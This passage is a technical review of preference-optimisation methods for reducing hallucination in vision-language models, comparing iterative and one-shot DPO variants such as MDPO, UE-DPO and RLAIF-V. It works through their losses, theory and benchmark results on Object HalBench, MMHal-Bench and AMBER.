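| Model | Object HalBench, response level (%) | Object HalBench, mention level (%) | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 48.67 | 14.55 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| After round 2, plain DPO | 13.67 | 3.45 | 2.86 | 0.34 |
| After round 2, weighted DPO | 12.33 | 2.99 | 3.01 | 0.30 |

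The weights improved all four measures slightly. The fall from 13.67% to 12.33% is a difference of four of the 300 descriptions, and the fall on MMHal-Bench is about four of the 96 answers, so both could be due to chance. The researchers also chose $\nu=3$ because it did best on Object HalBench, which favours the weighted version on that benchmark. Round 2 with plain DPO had already reduced the rate by 35 points, so the new pairs mattered far more than their weights.

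### Making the loss depend on the image

The DPO loss can fall even if the model ignores the image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MDPO* by training two copies of Bunny, an open 3-billion-parameter model. They trained both with standard DPO on the same 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, but removed all the images for one copy. The copy trained without images scored about the same as the other on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better.

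This suggests the model had learnt which kinds of text people or labellers prefer, regardless of the picture. Wang, Zhou and colleagues call this an unconditional preference. VLFeedback's mixed writing styles may make the problem worse than it would be in iterative DPO, but pairs from a single model can also contain cues in the text alone, as the first round of IRIS suggested.

MDPO adds a comparison in which the text stays the same and only the image changes. The chosen response $y_w$ appears once with the original image $m$ and once with $m'$, a random crop of less than 20% of the image:

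$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m')}\right)$$

Suppose $y_w$ describes the woman at the bus stop and her closed umbrella, and the crop shows only part of the shelter. If training raises the description's probability by the same factor for both images, the two log-ratios cancel and the loss stays at 0.693. The loss falls only if the description's probability, relative to the reference model's, is higher with the full photograph than with the crop.

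This doesn't guarantee that the model learns the right detail. It could lower the loss by recognising that the crop contains no woman, without learning to tell a closed umbrella from an open one. A random crop may also include everything the response mentions, in which case there is no good reason to prefer the original. A more precise test would change only the umbrella in the photograph, but such images are much harder to produce.

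### Keeping the chosen response probable

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also found that DPO often made the chosen response less probable. The loss allows this as long as the rejected response loses even more probability. They therefore add an anchor, which compares the chosen response's implicit reward with a fixed value $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m)}-\delta\right)$$

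$\delta$ is set to zero, so the anchor penalises the model most when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model.

In the earlier motorcycle example, the DPO loss was the same whether the good answer's log-ratio was 2 or −2. The anchor loss is 0.598 in the first case and 0.798 in the second, so the total loss is now lower for the model that makes the good answer more probable.

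The anchor is a penalty, not a strict limit, so the probability can still fall if the other terms outweigh it. If the reference resets every round, the anchor discourages a fall within that round but does nothing to reverse a fall from an earlier one.

Yu, Xu and colleagues use a likelihood term in their first round for a similar purpose, but its weight stays constant, while the anchor's effect weakens as the chosen response becomes more probable. In one of their examples, replacing the on-policy round with a second off-policy round produced repetitive text.

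The full MDPO loss is the sum of the DPO, image and anchor terms. Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared it with standard DPO on the same 10,000 pairs, with three passes over the data and $\beta=0.1$:

| Model | Object HalBench, response level (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER Cover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | 43.0 | 0.58 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
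| Bunny-3B with DPO | 44.3 | 0.56 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B with MDPO | 27.0 | 0.42 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.7 | 0.57 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO | 49.0 | 0.65 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with MDPO | 35.7 | 0.54 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Standard DPO improved neither model much, while MDPO reduced hallucination on all three benchmarks. Part of Bunny's gain may come from less complete answers, since its Cover fell by about eight points. This does not explain LLaVA's gain, because its Cover rose slightly. Experts who compared Bunny's MMHal-Bench answers rated MDPO's at least as good as standard DPO's in 89% of cases.

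This comparison adds the image term and the anchor together, so it can't show how much each contributed. However, the IRIS experiments provide separate evidence that an image comparison helps even without an anchor.

In MDPO's experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained in a single round on answers from other models and still hallucinated in 35.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 13.67% after Yu, Xu and colleagues' second round with plain DPO. The two studies used different labels and prompts, but the gap suggests that changing the loss does not fully make up for off-policy pairs.

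### Weighting individual tokens

A preference label applies to a whole response, although only a few words may explain why one response is better. UE-DPO, which Zhang, Mao and colleagues published in May 2026, weights tokens according to how well the model connects them to the image. They aim to concentrate training on visual details the model has not yet learnt to recognise.

The method compares the original image $m$ with a copy $m'$ blurred by random noise. For each token $y_t$ in a response, it computes two quantities from the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

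$$\Delta_t=\mathrm{logit}(y_t\mid m)-\mathrm{logit}(y_t\mid m')\qquad u_t=\mathrm{logit}(\hat y_t\mid m)-\mathrm{logit}(y_t\mid m)$$

Both use the same prompt and preceding words. The visual sensitivity $\Delta_t$ measures how much the clear image raises the token's score. In the uncertainty $u_t$, $\hat y_t$ is the token the model would predict from the blurred image. High uncertainty means that the model still favours this token when given the clear image.

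Suppose the next word in the chosen response is "closed", describing the umbrella. The model predicts "open" from the blurred image. Although the clear image shows that the umbrella is closed, the model still gives "open" a higher logit (6.0) than "closed" (5.2). The uncertainty of "closed" is the difference, 0.8.

UE-DPO then treats the two responses differently:

- In the chosen response, it selects the 40% of tokens with the lowest visual sensitivity and raises their weights, with the largest increases for the most uncertain tokens.
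- In the rejected response, it selects the 40% with the highest visual sensitivity and lowers their weights, again by more when uncertainty is high. This protects correct visual details that happen to appear in a bad answer.

The weights for selected tokens are:

$$\lambda_t=1\pm\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u_t-\mu}{s}\right)$$

The sign is plus for chosen responses and minus for rejected ones. Among the selected tokens, $\mu$ is a low quantile of the uncertainty and $s$ is its standard deviation. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\alpha$ is 0.3, so the weights range from 1 to 1.3 in chosen responses and from 0.7 to 1 in rejected ones. If "closed" is selected and its uncertainty is one standard deviation above $\mu$, its weight is 1.22.

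In the loss, each $\lambda_t$ multiplies the policy's log-probability for the token but not the reference model's. The margin is therefore usually negative at the start, even when the two models are identical. This is because log-probabilities are negative, so larger weights on the chosen response lower its score and smaller weights on the rejected response raise its score. The weights give more influence to particular words, and can also give pairs with more uncertain tokens more influence at the start.

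Zhang, Mao and colleagues compared UE-DPO with standard DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using two existing datasets:

| Training pairs | Loss | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | DPO | 0.60 | 22.9 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | UE-DPO | 0.48 | 17.4 |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 | DPO | 0.38 | 13.4 |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 | UE-DPO | 0.37 | 12.5 |

UE-DPO helped considerably with the RLHF-V pairs, whose chosen responses are human corrections. With the RLAIF-V pairs, in which models wrote both responses, the gain was only about one answer on MMHal-Bench and nine of AMBER's 1,004 descriptions. Switching from RLHF-V to RLAIF-V with standard DPO reduced hallucination more than changing the loss did, although the RLAIF-V dataset is also almost three times as large.

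Most of the benefit on the RLHF-V data came from weighting the chosen responses' tokens. Weighting only these tokens reduced the AMBER rate to 17.1%, while weighting only the rejected responses' tokens reduced it to 21.7%. The result did not depend heavily on $\alpha$, since values from 0.2 to 0.4 gave rates between 17.4% and 19.2%.

UE-DPO also reduced hallucination in a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model hallucinated in 43.2% of its Object HalBench descriptions before training, 30.6% after standard DPO and 16.7% after UE-DPO. But its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1%. Zhang, Mao and colleagues attribute lower accuracy to the model becoming more cautious and answering "yes" less often. They do not report Cover, so the AMBER results don't show whether the model also mentions fewer real objects.

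Training hardest on details that the model can't connect to the image is also risky. In one example, the chosen response correctly mentions other people in the distant background who are too small for the model to perceive reliably. Zhang, Mao and colleagues expect the extra weight to improve the model's understanding, though they acknowledge that its perception may limit this. If the model can't detect the people at all, training may instead teach it to mention distant people in similar scenes. A false detail in a chosen response can also have high uncertainty, and UE-DPO would then reinforce it more strongly than standard DPO would.

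Zhang, Mao and colleagues tested UE-DPO only on fixed datasets. In an iterative loop, the model would produce new pairs each round, and the small gain on the RLAIF-V data suggests that these pairs might leave UE-DPO less to correct. UE-DPO also needs the model to process both responses again with the blurred image, while the Rao-Kupper weights use only probabilities that DPO already computes.

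## Why a further round can reduce hallucination

Collecting and labelling new answers takes much longer than training on them, so a further round is worth the time only if it achieves something that longer training on the first round's pairs would not.

### Pairs that go out of date

*RLAIF-V* justifies further rounds as a response to distribution shift. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, but every update changes the model's answers. After enough updates, the pairs show errors the model no longer makes and leave out errors it makes now.

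Suppose a model invents a dog in 40% of its answers about bus stops and misdescribes an umbrella in 10%. Most of the rejected responses will involve dogs. If the first round cuts the dog error to 2% and leaves the umbrella error at 10%, the old pairs still mostly concern dogs, while a fresh sample from the updated model would contain five umbrella errors for every dog error. An update can also introduce new errors. The first round in the recipe of Yu, Xu and colleagues makes answers longer, which gives the model room to make claims that its earlier answers did not include.

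The main problem with relying on old pairs is that they include too few examples of the umbrella error. They do little direct harm, because DPO gives a pair little weight once the implicit reward ranks it correctly by a wide margin, so the dog pairs would mostly stop affecting the model.

A direct test would take a model that has finished one round and train two copies for the same number of updates, one on the old pairs and one on fresh pairs. Yu, Xu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a second round on pairs sampled from the current model, then repeated that round with reference answers as the chosen responses, which they call off-policy data. Both versions used the standard DPO loss:

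| Chosen responses in round 2 | Object HalBench, response level (%) | Object HalBench, mention level (%) | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 48.67 | 14.55 | 2.53 | 0.50 |
| Reference answers | 24.33 | 7.20 | 2.40 | 0.48 |
| Sampled from the current model | 13.67 | 3.45 | 2.86 | 0.34 |

The sampled responses did clearly better, by about 32 of the 300 descriptions on Object HalBench and 13 of the 96 answers on MMHal-Bench. However, both versions used fresh rejected responses, so the experiment tests the source of the chosen responses, not the age of the pairs. A difference in style could also explain the gap, as in the similar experiment in *RLAIF-V*.

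The version with reference answers still achieved 70% of the improvement on Object HalBench, but almost none on MMHal-Bench. This result fits the distribution-shift argument, because that version's rejected responses contained the model's current errors. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the model needed more training.

### The same reweighting, repeated

Even without any change in the data, the mathematics of DPO predicts that repetition will reduce hallucination. The exact solution of one round multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If every round resets the reference to the latest model, and the labels always imply the same reward $r$, then:

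$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{r/\beta}\propto\pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta},\qquad \pi_K\propto\pi_0\,e^{Kr/\beta}=\pi_0\,e^{r/(\beta/K)}$$

The last expression is also the solution of a single round with coefficient $\beta/K$. Three exact rounds at $\beta=0.3$ therefore give the same model as one round at $\beta=0.1$.

For a worked example, take a prompt to which the model gives a hallucinated answer 60% of the time and a truthful one 40% of the time. The truthful answer has a reward that is higher by 1, which means the labeller prefers it in 73% of comparisons, and $\beta$ is 1. The odds of hallucination start at $0.6/0.4=1.5$, and each round multiplies them by $e^{-1}=0.37$:

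| Exact rounds at $\beta=1$ | Odds of hallucination | Probability of hallucination | Single round with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% | None |
| 1 | 0.55 | 36% | $\beta=1$ |
| 2 | 0.20 | 17% | $\beta=1/2$ |
| 3 | 0.07 | 7% | $\beta=1/3$ |

With the reference fixed at the original model, every round would have the same solution and the rate would stay at 36%.

In this idealised setting, a smaller $\beta$ could achieve anything that a further round does. Any additional advantage must come from something the derivation omits: the limited number of pairs, answers that the samples do not cover, or fresh labels. If a model gives the correct answer to a hard question 2% of the time, five samples have only a 10% chance of including it. Once training on other prompts has raised the 2% to 10%, five samples include it 41% of the time, and the labeller can then mark it as the better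 answer. Fresh labels also help because the first set of pairs gives a good estimate of the reward only for answers similar to those in the pairs, and the model may now give different ones.

Yu, Xu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 for the second round. The derivation shows that, in the ideal case, one round at 0.1 reweights the answers as strongly as five rounds at 0.5, so the fall they report from 48.67% to 13.67% does not isolate the effect of repetition.

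In practice, training stops long before it reaches a round's exact solution. The labeller in *RLAIF-V* always prefers the answer with fewer rejected claims. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that wins every comparison has an infinite reward advantage, so the exact solution would give the losing answer zero probability after one round at any $\beta$. A further round also gives the model more updates, so some of its benefit may come from the extra training.

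Published results also depart from the ideal pattern, with hallucination falling much more slowly than it would if every round had the same effect on the odds. In Calibrated Self-Rewarding, the first round multiplied the 7-billion-parameter model's odds of hallucination by 0.38. Four more rounds like it would have brought the rate below 1%, but the rate was still 18.3% after the fifth round, which multiplied the odds by only 0.95. Some slowing would occur even in the ideal case, because prompts that the model almost always gets wrong improve slowly at first. But repeated reweighting would never remove an error that the labeller cannot detect, because such an error has no reward gap.

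### Answers the reference model almost never gives

The reweighting formula multiplies the reference model's probability, so a response with zero probability stays at zero. Yang and colleagues base their case for on-policy data on this property. They point out that if the policy gives some probability to a response while the reference model's probability for it approaches zero, the KL divergence between the two models goes to infinity. They conclude that DPO can never learn such a response. GPT-4V's corrections are often of this kind, but the current model's own samples are not. If Yang and colleagues are right, a further round helps because it provides chosen responses that the model can learn.

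Yu, Xu and colleagues make nearly the same argument. They assume that the weight on each response has an upper limit, so if a response's probability is negligible before training, it remains negligible afterwards.

The zero in this argument is a limit that language models don't reach, since they give every token a positive probability. A more realistic case is a response with a probability of $10^{-20}$. A 100-token answer has about this probability if its tokens have a typical probability of 0.63 each. Raising the response to a probability of 0.1, and scaling down all the others to make room, produces a KL divergence of:

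$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{10^{-20}}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1}\approx4.37-0.09\approx4.3\text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The divergence here is high but finite, and at $\beta=0.1$ it subtracts only 0.43 from the objective.

Whether the exact solution gives the response a probability of 0.1 depends on the reward and on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the response needs a reward about 4.4 higher than the alternatives, which is difficult but possible, since it corresponds to a labeller who prefers the response 98.8% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, the reward must be 22 higher, which no realistic set of labels would imply.

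Resetting the reference after each round makes it easier to raise the probability of a response that was initially very unlikely. With a reward advantage of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, one round of exact optimisation multiplies the odds of the response by about 22,000. Five rounds multiply them by about $5\times10^{21}$, which is enough to make a response with an initial probability of $10^{-20}$ the model's usual answer.

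Yang and colleagues also argue that the obstacle arises because an update on an unfamiliar chosen response sharply raises its implicit reward. In their account, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient then falls towards zero before the response becomes probable enough for the model to generate.

This argument has some force. With $\beta=0.1$, a log-ratio of 30 on the chosen response and 0 on the rejected one gives a margin of 3, which reduces the weight to 0.047. The chosen response is then $10^{13}$ times as probable as before, but if it started at $10^{-20}$, its probability is still only about one in ten million. Even so, the typical probability of its tokens has risen from 0.63 to 0.85. The model has learnt much of the wording, and it could use the same words in other answers.

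To support the theory, Yang and colleagues took 200 responses that GPT-4V had heavily revised. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between two models' predictions for the next token. They compared standard DPO with their own method, which first fine-tunes the model on reference answers and GPT-4V's corrections. The table gives the average over the tokens in a response and, in brackets, the highest value for any token, both averaged over the 200 responses:

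| Models compared | 7B model (nats) | 13B model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO and the original model | 0.039 (0.396) | 0.044 (0.421) |
| Fine-tuned model and the original model | 0.276 (1.839) | 0.174 (1.364) |
| Fine-tuned model before and after DPO | 0.025 (0.161) | 0.036 (0.349) |
| Fine-tuned model after DPO and the original model | 0.371 (2.288) | 0.261 (1.944) |

Standard DPO moved the 7B model about a tenth as far from the original as the full method did, and barely changed the average log-probability of the revised responses. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the KL constraint prevents DPO alone from moving the model that far.

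The measurements show that DPO made small changes with or without fine-tuning beforehand, and that fine-tuning accounts for most of the distance. They don't show why DPO's changes were small, since a low learning rate or a small number of updates would also limit them. Yang and colleagues measured KL divergence on single tokens in text that GPT-4V had revised, whereas the KL divergence in the DPO objective is averaged over whole responses drawn from the policy.

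Their ablation also shows that DPO without this fine-tuning can reduce hallucination, cutting LLaVA-1.5-7B's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 55.67% to 23.00%. If this training hardly raised the probability of the corrected responses, it probably worked mostly by lowering the probability of the model's own errors in the rejected responses.

### Whether the dominant wrong word stays dominant

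Yu, Xu and colleagues offer a second theoretical argument, about the choice of a single word. A model is about to complete the sentence "The umbrella is", and its most probable next word, $h$, is wrong. The training example contains a target word, $z$, and $c$ is any other correct word. They state in Remark 4.1 that an off-policy update does not shrink the gap $p_h-p_c$, so the wrong word would stay ahead of $c$ however long training continued.

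The proof has four steps:

1. Training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for imitating a target word, and changes only the last layer of the network.
2. An update of size $s$ then changes the probability of word $k$ from $p_k$ to $p_k-s\,p_k\,(p_k-\delta_k-f)$. Here $\delta_k$ is 1 for the target and 0 for other words, and $f=\sum_j p_j^2-p_z$.
3. For two words that are not the target, the new gap is the old gap minus $s\,[g(p_h)-g(p_c)]$, where $g(p)=p(p-f)$.
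4. Since $p_h$ is the larger probability, $g(p_h)\ge g(p_c)$.

The update subtracts a quantity that is zero or positive by step 4, so the gap cannot grow. The paper gets the sign wrong when it concludes from the same step that the gap cannot shrink.

An example makes the effect visible. The third column below applies the paper's own formula with $s=1$, which gives $f=0.14$. The last column shows an update with a rejected response as well:

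| Next word | Before | After imitating "closed" | After preferring "closed" to "open" |
|---|---|---|---|
| open (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| closed (target) | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| folded (correct) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| furled (correct) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Imitation cuts the gap between "open" and "folded" from 0.30 to 0.13. A weaker form of the remark still holds, because "open" remains more probable than "folded" as long as the steps are small. However, the remark does not cover the target word, "closed", which is now the most probable word. The model would therefore answer correctly, and the update meets the paper's definition of hallucination mitigation, which requires only that some correct word becomes more probable than the wrong one.

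The proof also doesn't depend on where the target word came from. An on-policy response containing "closed" would produce the same update, so the result can't explain a difference between on-policy and off-policy data.

The most important omission is the rejected response. If the two responses are identical up to this word and the rejected one continues with "open", DPO raises the logit of "closed" and lowers that of "open" by the same amount. It does not change the other words' logits. The last column shows the result of changing each of the two logits by 1. "Open" falls below "folded", so even the version of the remark that held without the rejected response does not hold for DPO.

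Sampling new rejected responses from the current model in every round seems well justified. DPO directly lowers the probability of "open" only if "open" appears in the rejected response. A response written by another model may contain a different mistake, such as the wrong colour, and training on it would do less to correct the error about the umbrella. Responses sampled from the current model contain its current mistakes. This is no reason, however, to prefer the model's own answers as the chosen responses.

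### Coverage in text-only models

Work on text-only models approaches the same question through coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO on a fixed dataset with online reinforcement learning, which samples from the policy as it trains. In their main setting, the reference model generates the data. Global coverage then requires one constant $C$ that satisfies the following condition for every possible policy $\pi$:

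$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy, whereas local coverage is enough for online reinforcement learning. Local coverage applies the same requirement only to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

Global coverage is a strict condition. For any response, some policy produces it with certainty, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. If one response has a probability of $10^{-20}$, $C$ must be at least $10^{20}$, and a guarantee with a constant that large has little practical use.

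DPO needs more because its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. A prompt might have three possible answers: a truthful one and a false one that appear in the preference pairs, and another false one that does not. Training can move probability from the first two answers to the third without changing the loss, as long as the first two fall by the same factor. An online method would generate the third answer, give it a low reward and include it in the KL penalty. Song and colleagues prove that a policy trained by DPO can have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, even though DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

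Yang and colleagues warn that the KL penalty keeps DPO too close to the reference model, while Song and colleagues warn that DPO may fail to enforce the penalty. Both can be right, because Yang and colleagues describe the exact solution of the objective and Song and colleagues describe what can happen when DPO trains on incomplete data. A further round addresses the problem that Song and colleagues describe. If training has moved probability to a false answer that was missing from the data, new samples are likely to include it, and the labeller can reject it. Song and colleagues leave methods that collect new labels during training to future work, so their theorem does not cover iterative DPO.

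HyPO runs DPO on fixed preference pairs and uses fresh, unlabelled samples from the current policy to control KL divergence from the reference policy. On a summarisation task, it did better than DPO in GPT-4's judgements and had lower KL divergence. It also did better on general chat benchmarks. Some of the benefit of sampling again may therefore come from limiting drift from the reference policy rather than from learning about new errors.

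The same theory may explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair. This can be desirable when every response in the data is flawed, because a model that generalises well may shift the probability to a better answer outside the dataset. Without such generalisation, DPO can instead raise the probability of a worse answer. Finding out which has happened requires sampling new responses from the model.

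Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, treat preference learning as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees a prompt, chooses one response and receives a reward. They design algorithms for fixed data, new data and a mixture of both. The algorithms use two standard methods: pessimism, which discounts rewards that the existing data support only weakly, and optimism, which favours responses whose reward is still uncertain. Practical versions outperformed DPO on text models.

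The multimodal loops in *RLAIF-V* and in the work of Yu, Xu and colleagues sample at random from the current model, without such a search.

Experiments on text models also show that fresh samples help, but the reason is still unclear. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found a clear advantage for online methods. They tested several explanations and report that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap on its own. This is consistent with the theorem of Song and colleagues, which concerns what a method can guarantee, not the size of the difference in practice.

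Tang and colleagues also found that offline training made models good at telling which of two responses was better but worse at generating responses, while online training had the opposite effect. If the same is true of multimodal models, a falling DPO loss on old pairs may not reliably indicate how many hallucinations new descriptions will contain.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) class both on-policy sampling and the negative gradient (the push against rejected responses) as mode-seeking, meaning that training concentrates probability on some good responses instead of spreading it over everything in the dataset. Remark 4.1 leaves out the negative gradient.

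### When two samples are too alike

Zhao and Li (2025), in *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)*, argue that two responses sampled from the same model often share errors and differ little, and so give DPO a weak signal. They instead use GPT-4V to compare the model's answer with a reference answer and write a short hint, such as a reminder to check an object's colour. The model then answers again with the hint in its prompt, and the new answer becomes the chosen response.

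The formal argument is that two samples from one policy have the same log-probability on average, so the expected difference is zero. But DPO measures each response against the reference model, so every pair starts with a margin of zero once the reference is reset to the current policy, whichever model generated the responses. Similar responses can even help, because training then concentrates on the words that differ.

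Zhao and Li's measurements also complicate their explanation. Their KL measure of the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses averaged 0.293 for pairs with hints, 0.172 for pairs that the model sampled in the ordinary way, and only 0.153 for pairs with an externally corrected response. Drawing both responses from one model therefore can't be the only cause of low contrast. Corrections usually keep most of the original wording, which would also lower the contrast.

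Errors shared by every sample are still a problem, but hints can help. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 14.5% to 10.5%, though the rate on Object HalBench fell only from 13.8% to 12.5%.

Zhao and Li describe the hinted answers as strictly on-policy because the same model writes them. But the hint changes the prompt, and without the hint the model might almost never give the same answer. Hints therefore widen the range of chosen responses but bring back some of the mismatch that on-policy sampling is meant to avoid.

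### Pairs borrowed from another model

In *RLAIF-V*, OmniLMM's first-round preference pairs also reduced errors in two LLaVA-1.5 models and two MiniCPM-V models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. This suggests that on-policy data, meaning pairs generated by the model being trained, is not essential.

The larger improvements are less surprising given that some of these models had more errors to remove. LLaVA-1.5-7B's starting hallucination rate on Object HalBench was almost three times OmniLMM's. The result is still evidence that DPO can learn from off-policy pairs.

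This may be consistent with the benefits of on-policy data if the pairs need to contain errors that the model being trained makes, whichever model produced them. However, the evidence that OmniLMM and LLaVA-1.5-7B make the same errors is weak. Their MMHal-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.81, but it falls to 0.46 without the questions about attributes, where both models scored best.

The two LLaVA models had no preference training before the borrowed pairs. A model at that stage still makes many common errors, such as naming objects that often appear in similar scenes, and another model's pairs are likely to include the same errors. If the distribution-shift argument is right, borrowed pairs should help less in a second or third round, after training has removed the common errors and left those particular to the model. One test would be to train one copy of an already improved LLaVA-1.5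 on OmniLMM's pairs and another on its own fresh pairs, with the same labeller and number of updates.

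## Iterative DPO compared with one-shot DPO and with online reinforcement learning

A further round of iterative DPO trains the model for longer, adds data and replaces old answers with fresh ones. One-shot DPO can also train for longer, by making more passes over its dataset, and can use a larger dataset. A fair comparison therefore has to isolate the effect of fresh answers.

### Dividing up the gain from two rounds

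The closest test is the two-round experiment by Yu, Xu and colleagues on LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which the second round used either reference answers or the model's own samples as the chosen responses. With the original model and the first round included, the improvement divides into three steps:

| Step | Object HalBench, response level (%) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| First round, reference answers as chosen responses | 55.00 to 48.67 | 0.61 to 0.50 |
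| Second round, reference answers as chosen responses | 48.67 to 24.33 | 0.50 to 0.48 |
| Same second round, own samples as chosen responses | 24.33 to 13.67 | 0.48 to 0.34 |

On Object HalBench, the second round with reference answers accounts for 59% of the total improvement, and the switch to the model's own answers as chosen responses accounts for 26%. On MMHal-Bench, the shares are 7% and 52%. So the second round seems to matter most for long descriptions, and using the model's own answers seems to matter most for short questions.

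However, the 59% is hard to attribute to repetition. Both rounds with reference answers trained the model to prefer a reference answer over one of its own hallucinated answers, but the first lowered the Object HalBench rate by 6 points and the second by 24. The rounds differed most in their training settings. The second made five passes over the data instead of one, with a smaller $\beta$ and no likelihood term. If each round used 6,400 pairs, the first made about 270 updates and the second 1,000.

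The missing control is to train the original LLaVA-1.5-7B for a single round with the second round's settings. If that lowered the rate to about 24%, the first round would have contributed almost nothing on this benchmark, and the method would be close to one-shot DPO with better settings.

The last step is a cleaner comparison, because both versions of the second round started from the same model and used the same prompts. The version with reference answers still had two advantages over an ordinary off-policy method: its rejected responses were fresh, and the filter had selected prompts that the current model answered inconsistently. A fixed dataset would have neither advantage, so the experiment probably understates the gap between fresh pairs and pairs collected once from another source, though it can't show how large that gap is.

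### Four rounds of RLAIF-V

RLAIF-V is the longer test of iterative DPO. Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B for four rounds, with 4,000 new instructions in each, and its response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 54.5% to 10.5%.

They also tested the model on RefoMB, their own benchmark, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's by checking both against a long description of the image. A score of 50% means the two models did equally well. On the 261 instructions in the test set, the 7-billion-parameter model's trustworthiness score rose from 36.8% to 44.4%, and its overall score, which also covers helpfulness, rose from 15.5% to 18.2%. These gains are much smaller than the gain on Object HalBench.

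Trustworthiness rose by 15 points on questions about the general content of an image and by 17 on creative writing, but fell by 6 on reasoning about attributes, a category with only 32 instructions. Training may have helped most on tasks that require long answers, since most of the claims that the labeller can reject come from those answers.

The four rounds used 16,000 instructions in total, so the final score doesn't separate the benefit of fresh answers from that of more data. A one-shot control would sample answers to all 16,000 instructions from the original model, label them the same way and train for the same number of updates.

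In the test of chosen responses described earlier, the version of RLAIF-V trained on prompts from the RLHF-V dataset reached 10.1% on Object HalBench, slightly better than the main model. If that version had only one round of training, the later rounds of the main run added little on this benchmark, but if it had four, the comparison doesn't show what effect the number of rounds had.

The other result is the baseline from the UE-DPO experiments, which trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with standard DPO on a fixed set of 16,000 RLAIF-V pairs. The trained model hallucinated in 13.4% of its AMBER descriptions and had a hallucination rate of 0.38 on MMHal-Bench. Yang and colleagues measured 16.2% and 0.38 for the original four-round RLAIF-V model.

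One-shot training on RLAIF-V's pairs thus did about as well as the four rounds. The comparison is inexact, because different groups trained and tested the models, and the two training sets may not contain the same pairs. Still, it suggests that once one team has sampled and labelled the pairs, another can train on them without repeating the loop, at least if its model is similar to the one that generated them.

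### One model, three scores

Differences of a few points between methods are common in this field, and so are differences of a few points between two tests of the same method. Three groups have measured some of the same 7-billion-parameter models on Object HalBench. The figures are response-level hallucination rates, in per cent:

| Model | Yu, Zhang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Yu, Xu and colleagues |
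|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.5 | 55.67 | 55.00 |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 10.5 | 16.00 | 14.67 |
| OPA-DPO 7B | Not tested | 13.00 | 14.00 |
| POVID 7B | Not compared here | 50.67 | 36.67 |

Yang and colleagues developed the one-shot method OPA-DPO. POVID, an earlier one-shot method, pairs reference answers with versions containing deliberately added errors.

The three groups' figures for the original model agree to within about a point, but their figures for RLAIF-V range from 10.5% to 16.0%, a difference of about 16 descriptions out of 300. The comparison by Peng and colleagues gave a fourth figure, 7.8%. The two figures for POVID are 14 points apart, a gap so large that the groups may have tested different versions of the model.

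The ranking of RLAIF-V's four rounds depends on which score is used. Its developers published 10.5%, which is better than OPA-DPO's own result of 13.0% and the 12.33% of the full two-round method of Yu, Xu and colleagues. But both of those results are better than either retest of RLAIF-V, so relying on a single group's retests would reverse the ranking.

The spread could have several causes. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model to remove randomness, but other groups may have decoded differently. The benchmark also uses a version of ChatGPT to extract objects, and OpenAI has changed its models over time.

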